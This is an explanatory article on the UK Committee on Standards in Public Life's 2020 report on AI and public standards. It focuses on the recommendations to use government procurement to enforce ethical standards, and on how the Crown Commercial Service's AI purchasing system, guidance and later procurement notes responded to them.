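# The Committee on Standards in Public Life's 2020 report on AI, and its call to use government purchasing to enforce public standards

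## The 2020 report and its two recommendations on procurement

*Artificial Intelligence and Public Standards* is a report by the Committee on Standards in Public Life, an independent body that advised the UK Prime Minister on ethical standards until the Ethics and Integrity Commission replaced it in October 2025. The Committee, then chaired by Jonathan Evans (Lord Evans of Weardale), released the report on 10 February 2020. Two of its fifteen recommendations concern procurement, the process by which a public body plans a purchase, invites bids, chooses a supplier and manages the contract. In these, the Committee asked the government to use its position as a large customer to make AI suppliers meet ethical standards.

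The Committee was set up in 1994. In its first report, it set out seven principles for anyone in public office: selflessness, integrity, objectivity, accountability, openness, honesty and leadership. They are commonly called the Nolan Principles, after the Committee's first chair, Lord Nolan. They apply to elected politicians, civil servants, the police and health workers, as well as people in private firms and charities who deliver public services. "Public standards" means the conduct that these principles require.

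### What the Committee found

The Committee gathered evidence for about a year, through meetings with experts and companies, roundtables, focus groups and an opinion poll. It found that public bodies were using little AI. Most of the examples it saw were still in development or at the proof-of-concept stage, with healthcare and policing furthest ahead. The recommendations on purchasing were therefore well timed, since most of the contracts they concerned did not exist yet.

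Contributors broadly agreed that the seven principles did not need rewriting for AI, and the Committee accepted this. It judged three of them to be most at risk, including openness, which requires office-holders to decide transparently and to withhold information only for clear and lawful reasons. The Committee found that the government was "failing on openness". The government published no central record of AI use. Even staff at the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for AI, and at the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), which advised the government on AI, could not find out which departments were using it.

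Accountability means answering to the public for decisions and submitting to scrutiny. AI can make it unclear which organisation or official is responsible for a decision, and can leave the official unable to explain it. The Committee thought it too early to say whether public bodies were coping with these problems. Objectivity requires decisions to be impartial, based on merit and free from discrimination. A machine learning system finds patterns in past data and applies them to new cases, so it can repeat past prejudice. The Committee cited a recruitment tool that Amazon developed in 2014, which learned to prefer men after being trained on the records of past successful applicants.

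The Committee addressed eight recommendations to government, national bodies and regulators, and seven to public and private service providers. The eight included calls for a clear account of the government's ethical principles for AI (three sets were in circulation), compulsory and published impact assessments, and guidelines on disclosing AI systems. The Committee advised against creating a new AI regulator. The seven for service providers cover how to run a system well, such as by assessing its risks at the design stage or telling citizens how to appeal against a decision.

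### Why the Committee turned to purchasing

Section 4.6 of the report reasons that most public bodies would buy their AI from outside suppliers, because they lacked the skills and resources to build it, and that some ethical properties are technical features a developer has to design in. For example, if a council wants to be able to tell a resident why a system flagged her benefit claim, the system must be able to show which variables drove the result. The council has to ask for that before the developer settles on a model.

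The Committee heard that making AI explainable was usually feasible. Most public sector systems would process simple, readable data such as demographic records, for which an interpretable model is about as accurate as an opaque one. In a poll, 51% of respondents said that an easy-to-understand explanation would make them more comfortable with public bodies using AI. Suppliers told the Committee that they could often make their products more explainable but that public buyers rarely asked. Explanation features can add cost, and some firms would rather protect their trade secrets. Some contributors thought this "commercial black box" was a worse obstacle than the technical difficulty of explaining a model.

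The suppliers' testimony matters more to the procurement recommendations than anything else in the report, because it suggests that suppliers had the capability but their customers did not demand it. Suppliers have reason to blame their customers, but officials also told the Committee that tenders (formal invitations to bid) and contracts did not typically include ethical provisions, and that anyone who did consider ethics often did so midway through development. Ian O'Gara of the consultancy Accenture said that ethical standards were "definitely not part of the procurement process". The Committee gave no count of tenders, so the evidence better supports the claim that ethical provisions were usually missing than the claim that they were always missing.

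The Committee also looked at the Digital Marketplace, an online service of the Crown Commercial Service (CCS), the agency that ran shared purchasing agreements for the public sector. According to the Cabinet Office, it handled about 25% of public sector technology purchases of common goods and services. To advertise there, a firm only had to complete a tick-box questionnaire, which did not mention managing standards.

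The Committee had made the same complaint in *Ethical standards for providers of public services* (2014), which examined outsourcing in general. It found that officials who commissioned services expected ethical conduct from providers but rarely spelled it out. It argued that the principles influence people less when it is less clear that they apply, and that providers were unlikely to think the principles bound them unless contracts and guidance put them in plain terms. It therefore asked the Cabinet Office to ensure that contracts addressed ethical standards and that providers committed to having arrangements to support them.

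AI makes the ambiguity worse. A company that runs a prison clearly delivers a public service, but one that licenses a risk-scoring program to the prison does so only indirectly, and its programmers may never have heard of the Nolan Principles.

The Committee returned to outsourcing four years later and found little real progress (announced in *'Limited Progress' on ethical standards in outsourced public services*, 2018). Its report that year proposed that commissioners issue a statement of intent setting out the ethical behaviour they expected of a provider. The government had still not formally responded by February 2020. Recommendation 5 was therefore at least the third request of its kind in six years, this time limited to AI.

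### Recommendations 5 and 6

Recommendation 5 is that "Government should use its purchasing power in the market to set procurement requirements" so that private companies developing AI for the public sector "appropriately address public standards". To do this, buyers should consider provisions for ethical standards early in the procurement process and have them "explicitly written into tenders and contractual arrangements".

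In recommendation 6, the Committee asked CCS to "introduce practical tools as part of its new AI framework", a purchasing agreement that CCS was then designing. The tools were meant to help public bodies, and other organisations that provide public services, find AI products "that meet their ethical requirements".

Recommendation 6 has a named recipient and a natural deadline, the launch of the new agreement, but the Committee addressed Recommendation 5 to "government" at large and set no date for it. The Committee said explicitly that impact assessments should be mandatory, but it left open whether every buyer of AI would have to apply the procurement requirements.

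The supporting text covers several means, which apply at different stages of a purchase and vary in force. The Committee wanted public bodies to consider ethical questions starting at the planning stage, while they are still deciding what to buy, because provisions introduced early are the most likely to last for the whole contract.

An entry condition is a requirement that a supplier must meet before it may bid or appear on a list. The Committee did not propose one outright, but the phrase "procurement requirements" could include one, and the criticism of the Marketplace questionnaire also suggests one. Such a condition treats all suppliers alike and is easy to apply. But it only separates firms that qualify from those that don't, so if nearly all qualify, it doesn't help a buyer tell which is better.

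The Committee was more definite about award criteria, the factors on which buyers score bids. It wanted buyers to include adherence to ethical standards among these factors, with "an appropriate weighting", so that firms committed to ethical behaviour would score higher and gain a competitive advantage. It did not say what weighting would be appropriate.

Contract terms bind the supplier after the award, and several contributors wanted them to include ethical provisions. They worried that a company might later cite commercial confidentiality to avoid saying how its algorithm works, which would obstruct both explanations and audits. Marion Oswald, a legal scholar at the University of Winchester, argued that public bodies should not accept such claims as an insurmountable barrier, especially where a tool affects fundamental rights. She wanted contracts to include, as standard, rights for the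 public body and source code escrow, in which a third party holds a copy of the code and releases it in agreed circumstances. The public could not use the Freedom of Information Act to request information from private providers, so what a citizen could learn about a bought system depended heavily on what the contract entitled the public body to see.

Monitoring is the last stage. A contract term has little effect if nobody checks the supplier's performance, and the Committee listed monitoring and evaluation among the points where buyers should consider ethics. It also treated a contract extension as another chance for the government to state what it expects.

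Recommendation 6, by contrast, would help buyers who already want to choose well. The Committee cited Canada's list of AI suppliers, which it described as a register of responsible AI companies, and suggested that the Marketplace could classify products by features such as explainability. CCS officials told the Committee that they wanted the Marketplace to have a more active role. But buyers would not be obliged to search by these labels, and the labels would be only as reliable as the checks used to assign them.

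### What a weighting does

The Committee did not give a figure for the weight of ethics in scoring, so the numbers in this example are invented. Two firms bid for a contract on which price counts for 40 points and quality for 60. Firm A is cheaper and scores 40 on price and 45 on quality, a total of 85. It wins over Firm B, which scores 34 and 48, a total of 82.

Now the buyer moves 10 points from quality to ethics. Quality counts for 50 points instead of 60, so the firms' quality scores shrink in proportion. Firm B has tested its system for bias and can show the results, so it earns 9 of the 10 ethics points, while firm A earns 3. If the buyer moves only 5 points, the firms earn the same shares of the ethics points, so firm B gets 4.5 and firm A gets 1.5.

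| Points for ethics | Firm A: price + quality + ethics | Firm B: price + quality + ethics | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 + 45 = 85 | 34 + 48 = 82 | A |
| 5 | 40 + 41.25 + 1.5 = 82.75 | 34 + 44 + 4.5 = 82.5 | A |
| 10 | 40 + 37.5 + 3 = 80.5 | 34 + 40 + 9 = 83 | B |

When the ethics criterion is worth 5 points, firm A still wins the contract, even though the buyer scores the criterion honestly and firm B does three times as well on it. Each point moved to ethics lowers A's total by 0.45 and raises B's by 0.1, so A's 3-point lead disappears only when ethics is worth about 5.5 points.

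The example also depends on assessors being able to tell the two firms apart on ethics. If both had earned 6 of the 10 ethics points, A would have won by 83.5 to 80, and giving ethics more weight would not have helped B. Equal scores are quite likely where bidders need only provide a general statement of good intentions, which any competent bid-writer can produce.

### Buyers, existing regulators or a new one

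All these methods depend on public buyers knowing what to ask for and being able to judge the answers. The main dispute over recommendation 5 is whether buyers can do this, and it is connected to the Committee's decision not to recommend a dedicated regulator.

Some contributors suggested a single AI regulator, a statutory body that would license technology and lead on standards, similar to the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority. Most thought this impractical. The risks differ between policy areas, so review would have to be done sector by sector, and a new body would overlap with each sector's existing regulators. Helen Margetts of Oxford and the Alan Turing Institute told the Committee that those regulators had built up expertise because they had to deal with AI in their own markets. The Committee agreed, and proposed that CDEI should advise them and identify gaps, with a statutory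 footing to protect its independence. Kazim and Koshiyama used this conclusion as the title of their short commentary on the recommendations, *No AI Regulator*.

The Committee's own comparison of medicine and policing raises doubts about relying on an advisory body. Medical practitioners were confident about AI because medicine already had clinical trials, reporting standards and a professional system for testing new methods. Policing, which the Committee considered far more representative of the public sector, had no clear process for evaluating or buying new technology. Where no strong sector regulator exists, an advisory body that cannot stop a deployment leaves much of the checking to the buyer.

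Philip Sales (Lord Sales), a Justice of the UK Supreme Court, had made the case for a new body three months earlier in a lecture, *Algorithms, Artificial Intelligence and the Law* (2019). He argued that a department should assess an algorithm's impact before deploying it, but may lack the technical ability to do this well, particularly if it has contracted out the coding because the expertise lies in the private sector. He thought Parliament and the public were no better placed. He proposed an expert commission of coding technicians, assisted by lawyers and ethicists, to review programs before deployment and again once they were running. The commission would publish as much of its findings as possible. It could see commercially sensitive code on condition of confidentiality, which would solve the trade-secrets problem without each buyer having to negotiate its own access.

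Sales acknowledged that the commission would be expensive, that finding all the important algorithms would be "by no means straightforward", and that one expert elite would be monitoring another. He thought the cost was proportionate to the risk and that making the commission's procedures open would partly address the concern about elites.

Albert Sanchez-Graells, a professor of economic law, later attacked the use of procurement as regulation more directly. He was writing about the government's 2023 AI policy, which also ruled out a new regulator, rather than the Committee's report, but his argument applies to recommendation 5. In the University of Bristol's *Guaranteeing public sector adoption of trustworthy AI*, he argued that public buyers lack digital skills, rely on consultants, and have a conflict of interest because their organisation wants the system running. His article *Responsibly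 Buying Artificial Intelligence* (2024) calls faith in procurement a "regulatory hallucination".

Orla Lynskey reviewed that article for Jotwell, an online journal of legal reviews, and identified two assumptions that it challenges. The first is that a procurement team can restrain the department that will use the system, but the team normally works on that department's behalf. The second is that the public body makes the rules and the supplier follows them. But without detailed public guidance, buyers rely on industry standards, and suppliers decide what compliance means in practice.

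Accuracy standards are hard to set because no single threshold, such as 90%, suits every use. Errors do more harm in some settings than in others, and accuracy can conflict with explainability or fairness. Sanchez-Graells (2024) pointed out in *Public Procurement, Digitalisation, and the Values Challenges* that the buyer has to set a level for each case and decide how to measure it, over what period, how many faulty outputs in a row to tolerate and what the supplier must do about them. These questions recur throughout the contract, and a large technology company is usually better equipped to answer them than its customer. Enforcement mostly falls to the unit that uses the system, which may waive a requirement so that it can meet its own targets. He proposed an independent authority that would certify standards before buyers could rely on them and license AI systems before public bodies deployed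 them.

How far this undermines recommendation 5 depends on the requirement. A buyer needs only modest expertise to ask for an explanation feature or a right to inspect the code, and the suppliers' evidence suggests that many would agree if asked. Requirements on bias are much harder to enforce. The Committee itself found that public bodies needed guidance on how to measure bias, so a buyer in 2020 could forbid discrimination in a contract but had no agreed way to test for it. A licensing authority would help with this, though someone would still have to choose between the licensed products and manage the contract. The Committee was probably right that purchasing could do more than it was doing, though its critics were probably also right that purchasing alone would not be enough.

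Four questions bring out how much any particular procurement measure can do:

1. At what stage of a purchase does it act? Some features are out of reach once the developer has settled the design.
2. Whom does it bind? A duty on suppliers has little effect if buyers are free to leave it out of their tenders.
3. What evidence does it demand? A signed statement is easy to produce, while test results or access to the system give an assessor something to check.
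4. What follows if a supplier falls short? It may face exclusion, a lower score, a claim for breach of contract, or nothing at all.

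## The government's first answer: buying guidelines and an AI purchasing system

The government replied to the Committee on 19 May 2021, fifteen months after the report came out. The reply, *Government Response to the Committee on Standards in Public Life's 2020 Report* (2021), came from the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS). Matt Warman, the Minister for Digital Infrastructure, signed it and thanked Lord Evans for his "forbearance" during the pandemic.

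DCMS answered recommendations 5 and 6 together by describing work the government had already finished. Guidelines for buying AI came out in June 2020, and an electronic list of AI suppliers opened that September. DCMS made no new commitment in its answer and did not say whether the government accepted the core of recommendation 5, that buyers should write ethical standards into tenders and contracts.

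Some of this work predated the Committee's recommendations. DCMS traced the guidelines to an agreement that its Secretary of State signed with the World Economic Forum at Davos in 2018. *Office of AI publishes procurement guidelines* (Say, 2019) reported that the Office for AI, the government's AI policy unit, had published a draft by September 2019. The government could fairly cite existing work in its response, but the guidelines are weak evidence that the Committee changed anything. The supplier list is better evidence, because CCS indicated while preparing it that it would take the Committee's report into account, according to UKAuthority's *CCS launches automation marketplace*.

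The other six answers were mostly plans. The government would pilot a way of disclosing the algorithms it used, and the Equality and Human Rights Commission would write guidance on AI and equality law. DCMS did not commit to compulsory, published impact assessments. It referred the Committee to questions in the Data Ethics Framework, the government's guidance for public servants on using data and AI responsibly.

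### The Guidelines for AI Procurement

The Office for AI's *Guidelines for AI procurement* (2020) came out of the project with the World Economic Forum and a pilot in the Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy. They begin with ten general considerations and then give advice for four stages of a purchase.

During planning, a department should assemble a team with technical, commercial and ethical knowledge, and find out whether it has suitable data before it approaches suppliers. It should also start assessing the system's likely effects on people. Since nobody can complete this assessment before knowing the system's specification, the department should revisit it at set decision points, when it can still stop the project.

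The invitation to tender should describe a problem and let suppliers propose the technology. This advice could have worked against the Committee's aims, because how well a system's results can be explained depends partly on the model the supplier picks. The Office for AI therefore told buyers to make explainability a design criterion and to avoid "black box" algorithms. Buyers should also disclose known flaws in their data, ask how the supplier's model selects its variables and what data it was trained on, and consider requiring independent audits.

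When evaluating bids, the department should look for good practice, such as testing a model under a range of conditions, or an internal ethics policy with examples of its use. The Office for AI warned buyers not to expect a fully detailed plan, because AI projects change as they progress. That is realistic, but it means assessors will often score a firm's general approach before there is a finished product to examine.

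After the contract is awarded, the buyer and supplier should keep testing the model's accuracy, train the staff who will use it, and keep logs that let an auditor trace how the supplier built and tested it. The contract should also specify what happens to the system and its data when the contract ends.

The guidelines are close in substance to what the Committee wanted, and they cover the planning stage, where the Committee thought ethical provisions had the best chance of lasting. But nobody has to follow them. The Office for AI aimed them at central government departments and added that other public bodies "may also follow" them. It suggested no weighting for ethics and supplied no model contract clause. Sanchez-Graells's objection that public buyers lack digital skills applies here too. The Office told departments to consider roles such as data architect and data scientist, and advised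 those without the expertise to consult professional networks.

The guidelines are still current. Their Office for AI page, as archived in December 2025, showed no withdrawal notice and no update since 8 June 2020, and the government still listed them in its data ethics guidance in May 2026. The UK Government (2025) published an *Artificial Intelligence Playbook* in February 2025 with a chapter on buying AI, but it replaced the Cabinet Office's *Generative AI Framework for HMG*, not the 2020 guidelines. The same month, the UK Government's *PPN 017 Improving transparency of AI use in procurement* referred buyers to the 2020 guidelines as existing guidance.

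The Office for AI promised to update the guidelines as government use of AI developed, but that has not happened, and they are now outdated. They deal mostly with machine learning systems that a department commissions or adapts using its own data. A department that buys access to a general-purpose language model has little say over the training data and cannot ask for a different design, so it will find much of the advice on drafting requirements hard to use.

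### How a firm joins and how a buyer chooses

DCMS called CCS the "ultimate implementers" of the guidelines, and the AI purchasing system was CCS's way of implementing them. The system, RM6200, is a "dynamic purchasing system", an electronic list that suppliers can join at any time. Government departments, councils, police forces, NHS bodies, schools and charities can all buy through it.

Applicants follow *Dynamic Purchasing System (DPS) Needs*, published by Crown Commercial Service (CCS). A firm registers online and completes two questionnaires, a standard one for public suppliers and one specific to this list. In the second, it selects the services it can deliver. CCS checks the answers. If something is wrong, the firm and CCS have up to fifteen working days to fix it. A rejected firm can apply again. A firm that passes accepts the non-negotiable contract terms online and joins the list.

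CCS can reject a firm that has no lawful equality policy, refuses the government's general code of conduct for suppliers, or lacks the required insurance. The firm also needs a Cyber Essentials certificate, which covers basic protection against online attacks. A firm that will use subcontractors must pay at least 75% of its supply chain invoices within 60 days. None of the listed grounds for rejection concerns AI ethics, so CCS has no listed ground for rejecting a firm that has never tested its product for bias.

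A buyer starts by filtering the list of suppliers. Crown Commercial Service's *Buyer Needs*, the specification in the bid pack, sets out four filters: the scope of the work (early advice, a licence with support, or both), the type of AI, the medical use if there is one, and the sector. None of them covers ethics or features such as explainability, so the filtering step does not do what recommendation 6 asked.

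The buyer then exports the filtered list and invites every firm on it to bid. Leaving out an eligible supplier could breach procurement rules, according to *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, the Government Commercial Agency's current web page for the system. The export is valid for only two working days, because new firms may join. Bidders get at least ten days to respond. The buyer then scores the bids against its own criteria and awards the contract.

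A buyer who cares about ethics therefore has to address ethics in the tender, through the specification, questions and scoring. CCS supplied two documents to help.

### The letter of understanding and the question template

The first is Crown Commercial Service's *Data Ethics Letter of Understanding* (2020), a two-page document for a supplier's representative to sign. Its stated purpose is to uphold high ethical standards in line with the Committee's report, which it cites by title. It was the government's most direct response to the recommendations that year.

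The letter covers the right subjects. A supplier should be able to describe how it makes results understandable to people without expertise, how it reduces bias, how it protects data, and how much human decision-making remains at critical points. But CCS qualified these expectations in several ways:

- They matter where a buyer "has stated that there is an ethical dimension" to the tender. The signatory undertakes to bid for such work only if willing to deliver the ethical part as well as the technical part.
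- Suppliers "may be asked" for evidence that they followed the Data Ethics Framework, and only at the award of a contract.
- The list of requirements is "an example and not exhaustive", which the buyer or CCS may develop further.
- Suppliers must help CCS to develop ways of measuring their ethical performance, if CCS requires it.

Suppose a council wants software that picks out benefit claims for closer checking. If it declares that the purchase has an ethical dimension, a firm that has signed the letter should bid only if it is willing to meet the council's ethical requirements, and the council can ask for evidence. If the council says nothing about ethics, the firm can offer the same software and most of the commitments it signed don't apply, even though the risk to claimants is the same.

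There is a case for some condition, because a program that sorts an agency's old files needs less scrutiny than one that flags benefit claims, and the Office for AI had warned buyers not to deter small firms with unnecessary burdens. But CCS tied the condition to the buyer's declaration rather than to what the system would do, and a buyer who has not noticed a risk will not declare one. The letter also does not define an "ethical dimension". A compulsory impact assessment would have given buyers a firmer basis for deciding, but DCMS had not committed to requiring one.

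The second document, Crown Commercial Service's *Data ethics requirements for RM6200 Artificial Intelligence Suppliers*, is a template of questions that "could be added" to a tender with an ethical dimension. Bidders may have to say what data trained the model, which variables contributed most to a result, and how they will detect and correct bias. They may also have to say whether they would allow independent audits by a third party and, if not, why not. Suppliers had told the Committee that public buyers rarely asked for explainable products, and buyers could now copy a question about explainability from the template.

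The template gives buyers less help with judging the answers. It has no scoring guide and no examples of good or bad responses, and most items ask bidders to describe or explain something rather than show test results. It also looks hastily assembled. Several items appear twice, and one is an instruction to buyers on what to put in their tender, apparently carried over from guidance.

A bidder's answers can still become contract terms, because the contract documents include a schedule for the supplier's tender, Order Schedule 4, which a buyer can make part of the contract. In one completed order form, *DPS Schedule 6 (Order Form Template and Order Schedules)*, the buyer did this for six months of work starting in January 2026. If a bidder promises to allow audits, for example, the buyer can make that promise part of the contract by including the bid. A buyer can therefore do most of what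 recommendation 5 describes within this system if it declares the ethical dimension, asks the questions, gives the answers some weight and attaches the bid, but the system does not require any of these steps.

### The "baseline ethical standard"

DCMS told the Committee that setting up the system had included a "baseline ethical standard that suppliers must meet to be added to the marketplace", and gave the Data Ethics Framework as an example. The documents do not support the claim that suppliers had to meet such a standard to join.

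The grounds for rejection include neither such a standard nor refusal to sign the letter of understanding. Crown Commercial Service's *DPS Appointment Form* (2022) lists the documents that make up the supplier's agreement with CCS, and the letter is not among them. The list includes 23 template schedules for individual orders, on subjects from staff transfer to Scottish law, and none has ethics in its title.

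The best support for DCMS is in the specification, which is part of the agreement. One line, under "Ordering", reads: "Suppliers must comply with Buyer requirements in respect of AI ethical standards". Another obliges suppliers to meet existing and future government guidelines. These are real duties, and a supplier who accepted them could hardly complain if a buyer later raised ethics. But the first has no content until a buyer sets a requirement, and the second would be difficult to enforce against a particular product because it is so general.

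In the UK Government's *Data Ethics Framework* (2020), public servants score their own project from 0 to 5 on principles such as accountability and fairness. DCMS explained that the scores show a team where more work is needed. A framework written for that purpose can improve a project, but it does not fill the gap, because it sets no standard that a supplier could pass or fail before joining a list.

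The same system sets a baseline for cyber security. A supplier must hold a certificate to join, send CCS a copy after appointment, and comply with a dedicated schedule while it stays on the list. If it does not, CCS can end the contract for material default. No comparable certificate for AI ethics existed in 2020, so CCS could not have copied this model exactly. But it could have required every applicant to answer a few of the template's questions and published the answers for buyers to compare.

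Maija Banks, CCS's category manager for AI, also described the rules as stricter than they were. In *AI – how to navigate a brand-new marketplace*, Banks told health service readers that all suppliers on the agreement "need to" address bias and make their results explainable to non-experts. The letter gives the same points as examples of what a supplier "should" be able to do. A buyer who relied on the article might assume that CCS had already checked these things and leave them out of the tender.

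In a House of Lords debate on 9 September 2021, the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones (2021, *Standards in Public Life*) acknowledged "some progress", including the new procurement guide. He thought the government was producing principles and guidelines but lacked risk-based impact assessment and any means of ensuring compliance, such as regular audits, inspection and independent oversight. He also wanted a public register of algorithms and a way for people to challenge a biased decision. He was speaking about public sector AI in general and did not examine the purchasing system, but his criticism applies well to it, because CCS set sensible expectations and assigned nobody to check whether suppliers met them.

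### Size and present state

The system opened to suppliers on 5 August 2020 and to buyers on 3 September. CCS has also given December 2020 as the launch date, but its application timetable, contract form and later notices support September, as does the government's response.

In its first notice, Crown Commercial Service (2020) estimated the system's value at £200 million. The bid pack forecast spending of £25 million in the first year and £50 million in each of the next three, or £175 million in all. The official estimate stayed at £200 million until 21 November 2025, when the agency doubled it to £400 million. Crown Commercial Service (2023) now shows the higher figure because the agency edited that notice the same day.

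These figures are estimates, and CCS does not guarantee suppliers any business. Its successor's public page does not show how many suppliers there are or how much public bodies have spent, and buyers must log in to see the list of suppliers. The agency should know the total spent, since suppliers pay it 1% of everything they invoice under the system. Without that figure, outsiders cannot tell how much of the government's AI spending these arrangements cover, or how often buyers declare an ethical dimension.

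Some orders placed through the system were for sensitive work. Under its *Order Form* (2021), the Department for Work and Pensions bought a trial of job matching for Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, from FutureFit AI.

CCS planned for the system to last eighteen months, with up to two extensions of a year each, but has since extended it five times. The agency said in *Artificial Intelligence Dynamic Purchasing System* (2022) that it needed time to design a replacement, and it gave the same reason in *Extension of existing Dynamic Purchasing System for Artificial Intelligence DPS* (2025). The system will now run until 23 February 2029, nearly eight and a half years after it opened.

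In December 2025 the UK government updated the framework on which the letter of understanding relies, now called the *Data and AI Ethics Framework*, but the letter has not been revised to match. CCS became the Government Commercial Agency on 1 April 2026, and the agency's page for the system still lists the letter as version 1.0.

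## The 2023–24 progress check and the disclosure questions for bidders

Lord Evans returned to the 2020 recommendations in July 2023, two years after the government replied to them. In *Artificial Intelligence and Public Standards Report Follow Up*, Evans (2023) told the heads of departments and other public bodies that technology's effect on public services would depend on how they used and governed it. On 11 July Evans (2023) asked Viscount Camrose, the Minister for AI and Intellectual Property, what progress the government had made on the first eight recommendations. He also sought a meeting with Henry de Zoete, the Prime Minister's adviser on AI.

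Purchasing was not prominent in these letters. Evans told the minister that the Committee particularly wanted to know whether the government still favoured light-touch regulation, what CDEI would do in future, and how existing regulators would get support. CCS did not respond on recommendations 5 and 6 until 16 November. Its chief executive, Simon Tse, called them "additional recommendations" that CCS had received by email on 19 September.

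The Committee also wrote to 49 regulators, of which 25 replied, and to 31 public bodies, of which 13 replied. Most of the 13 were in the early stages of using AI, and one sent a nil return. The questions for public bodies covered the subjects of the seven recommendations to service providers, such as bias, oversight and appeals. The Committee did not ask them what they required of their suppliers, so the survey could not show whether ethical provisions had become more common in tenders since 2020.

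The Committee had decided to rely on existing regulators, supported by an advisory body. Almost all the regulators that replied were reviewing their practices, but several wanted more expert help. The Office for Statistics Regulation said that an advisory body of the kind the Committee had proposed would be useful. The Committee had wanted CDEI to take on that role, but the government had given it to a central team, and by then CDEI mainly developed tools to help organisations adopt AI responsibly.

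The Committee on Standards in Public Life published *AI and Public Standards*, its progress update, on 6 March 2024. The Committee said it was summarising what organisations had told it, not assessing current AI policy.

### What CCS told the Committee

Tse's letter appears at the end of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Department for Science, Innovation & Technology input to the Committee on Standards* (2024). That department (DSIT) had been responsible for AI policy since 2023. On recommendation 5, Tse cited the 2020 buying guidelines and a forthcoming framework on generative AI, the kind that produces text, images and other content. He then listed four things that CCS intended to do:

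- review the terms of the AI purchasing system and other technology agreements, to make sure they suited AI;
- write guidance for buyers on every agreement through which they might buy AI;
- write guidance on AI in procurement itself, covering both buyers who use it and suppliers who use it to write bids;
- work with the Cabinet Office on guidance or a Procurement Policy Note (PPN), a notice that tells public buyers about policy or good practice.

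On recommendation 6, Tse repeated DCMS's claim about a "baseline ethical standard" for suppliers. But the same passage includes the criticism that more could be done to help public bodies find AI products that met their ethical requirements, "which has not been done".

It is unclear who wrote this remark, because it includes the words "we said in our report" and the report was the Committee's. Perhaps the Committee's staff had drafted an assessment and CCS copied it into the reply, or left it there by mistake. The remark is therefore better evidence of what the Committee thought in autumn 2023 than of what CCS thought. But Tse signed the letter without disputing the remark, and next promised buyers' guidance that would cover ethical requirements.

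In its update, the Committee gave the baseline standard as CCS's answer to recommendation 6 and left out the remark and the four intentions. The Committee published Tse's letter separately on the same day, so it did not conceal anything, but anyone who read only the update would have thought CCS had largely dealt with the recommendation.

The Committee was also generous in its entry on recommendation 5. It credited the Central Digital and Data Office, a government technology unit, with recent guidance on procuring and using generative AI, but the Committee's link for the procurement guidance leads to the guidelines of June 2020. The only new procurement measure it reported was DSIT's plan for a minimum standard for AI suppliers.

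### What became of the four intentions

Crown Commercial Service (CCS) did write the guidance for buyers. Its *Buyer's Guidance* is undated but refers to a policy note of March 2024, so it must be later. CCS advised buyers to consider data ethics from the start and named eight agreements through which they could buy AI. It also directed them to its existing template of ethics questions, which it now described as a checklist for suppliers that "will mitigate bias". A list of questions can mitigate bias only if somebody judges the answers and acts on them.

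This guidance does more for recommendation 5 than for recommendation 6. Buyers can use it to decide what to put in a specification, but not to find out which suppliers have explainable products or have tested for bias. CCS's successor, the Government Commercial Agency, still offers the document as *Buyer's guidance* to anyone who fills in a contact form.

There is no sign that the contract review led to new terms. The Government Commercial Agency still lists almost all the terms of the AI purchasing system as version 1.0. CCS may have reviewed them and found them adequate. In 2025, the Cabinet Office revised its template for large service contracts to reflect current policy notes. Its *Model Services Contract List of Changes* (2025) has entries for the notes on carbon, late payment, modern slavery and cyber security, but none for the note on AI.

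That note, which CCS had planned to work on with the Cabinet Office, was published. It provides part of the promised guidance on AI in procurement, covering suppliers who use AI to write bids but not buyers who use AI to summarise or score them. CCS does not appear to have published guidance on buyers' use of AI for these tasks elsewhere.

### The disclosure questions

The UK Government's *PPN 02/24 Improving Transparency of AI use in Procurement* came out on 25 March 2024, nineteen days after the Committee's update. It applies to central government departments, their executive agencies and non-departmental public bodies, which carry out public functions at arm's length from ministers. Other public bodies, such as councils, "may wish to apply" it. Organisations within its scope only have to "note" its provisions, and a UK Government summary describes its questions for bidders as optional.

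The note has three sample questions that a buyer can add to a tender. Two are alternative ways to find out whether a bidder used AI to write its bid. One starts with a yes-or-no question and the other goes straight to the details, but both require the bidder to confirm that it has checked any AI-generated answers for accuracy. The Cabinet Office was concerned about "hallucination", the tendency of language models to produce plausible but false statements.

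In the remaining question, the bidder must state whether AI forms part of the products or services it would provide and, if so, describe how. Only this question, of the three, has much bearing on public standards, and buyers can use it well beyond the AI purchasing system. The Cabinet Office warned that AI was becoming common in services that buyers do not think of as AI, such as video conferencing systems that also transcribe or translate meetings. A buyer of such a system would probably want a contract term to stop the supplier from training AI models on those meetings without written approval.

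Buyers should not score the answers to these questions or consider them when evaluating bids. They can score other AI questions specific to the contract if they comply with procurement law and explain the scoring in the tender documents.

This means that a department has to anticipate the use of AI before it sees the bids, and write a scored question for any bidder that uses it, if it wants to compare bidders on that use. Suppose a department invites bids to handle complaints from the public and expects people to do the work. One bidder discloses that a language model will sort the complaints by urgency. The department wants to know how well the model sorts complaints written in poor English, but it cannot award points for this because the tender documents had no scored question about it. It can still ask for clarification, visit the supplier or adjust the contract terms.

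The note is therefore a weak way to enforce public standards. Buyers don't have to ask for the information, and those who do receive it with the bids, long after the planning stage. The evidence is the bidder's own description, and the sample questions leave out bias, explainability, test results and audits. Buyers can respond to a worrying answer with closer checks or extra contract terms, but not with a lower score.

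The government reissued the note as *PPN 017* (2025) on 17 February 2025 to match the terminology of the Procurement Act 2023. The Cabinet Office said the update did not change policy. PPN 017 applies to procurements that begin on or after 24 February 2025. The older note still covers purchases under the previous law, which appear to include orders through the AI purchasing system. PPN 017 gives November 2023 as the original issue date. This is probably a mistake, because CCS was still only planning to work on a note in mid-November.

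### Too much information and too little

Sanchez-Graells criticised the note in *Did you use AI to write this tender?* within days of its publication. He argued that buyers would collect information about bid-writing that they could not lawfully act on, while disregarding information about the service itself.

Sanchez-Graells thought that buyers who checked AI-assisted bids more closely than others would risk breaching the principle of equal treatment. Any bid can be misleading, no matter who wrote it, so he thought buyers should check every bid to the same standard. The Cabinet Office had compared AI with a hired bid writer, but he knew of no guidance that told buyers to check whether firms had hired one. A hired writer might also use AI without telling the bidder. He preferred that every bidder confirm its bid was accurate, and that buyers use their existing power to exclude firms that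 negligently provide misleading information.

Sanchez-Graells's objection to the question about the service is more important for recommendation 5. A supplier's use of AI to do the work affects whether the bid meets the specification, how good it is, or what the contract should require. He therefore argued that buyers have a duty to evaluate this information, and that labelling it "for information only" is misleading. He also thought the question implied that bidders were free to decide whether to use AI. Finally, he pointed out that the note has no advice on whether introducing AI halfway through a contract is a permissible change.

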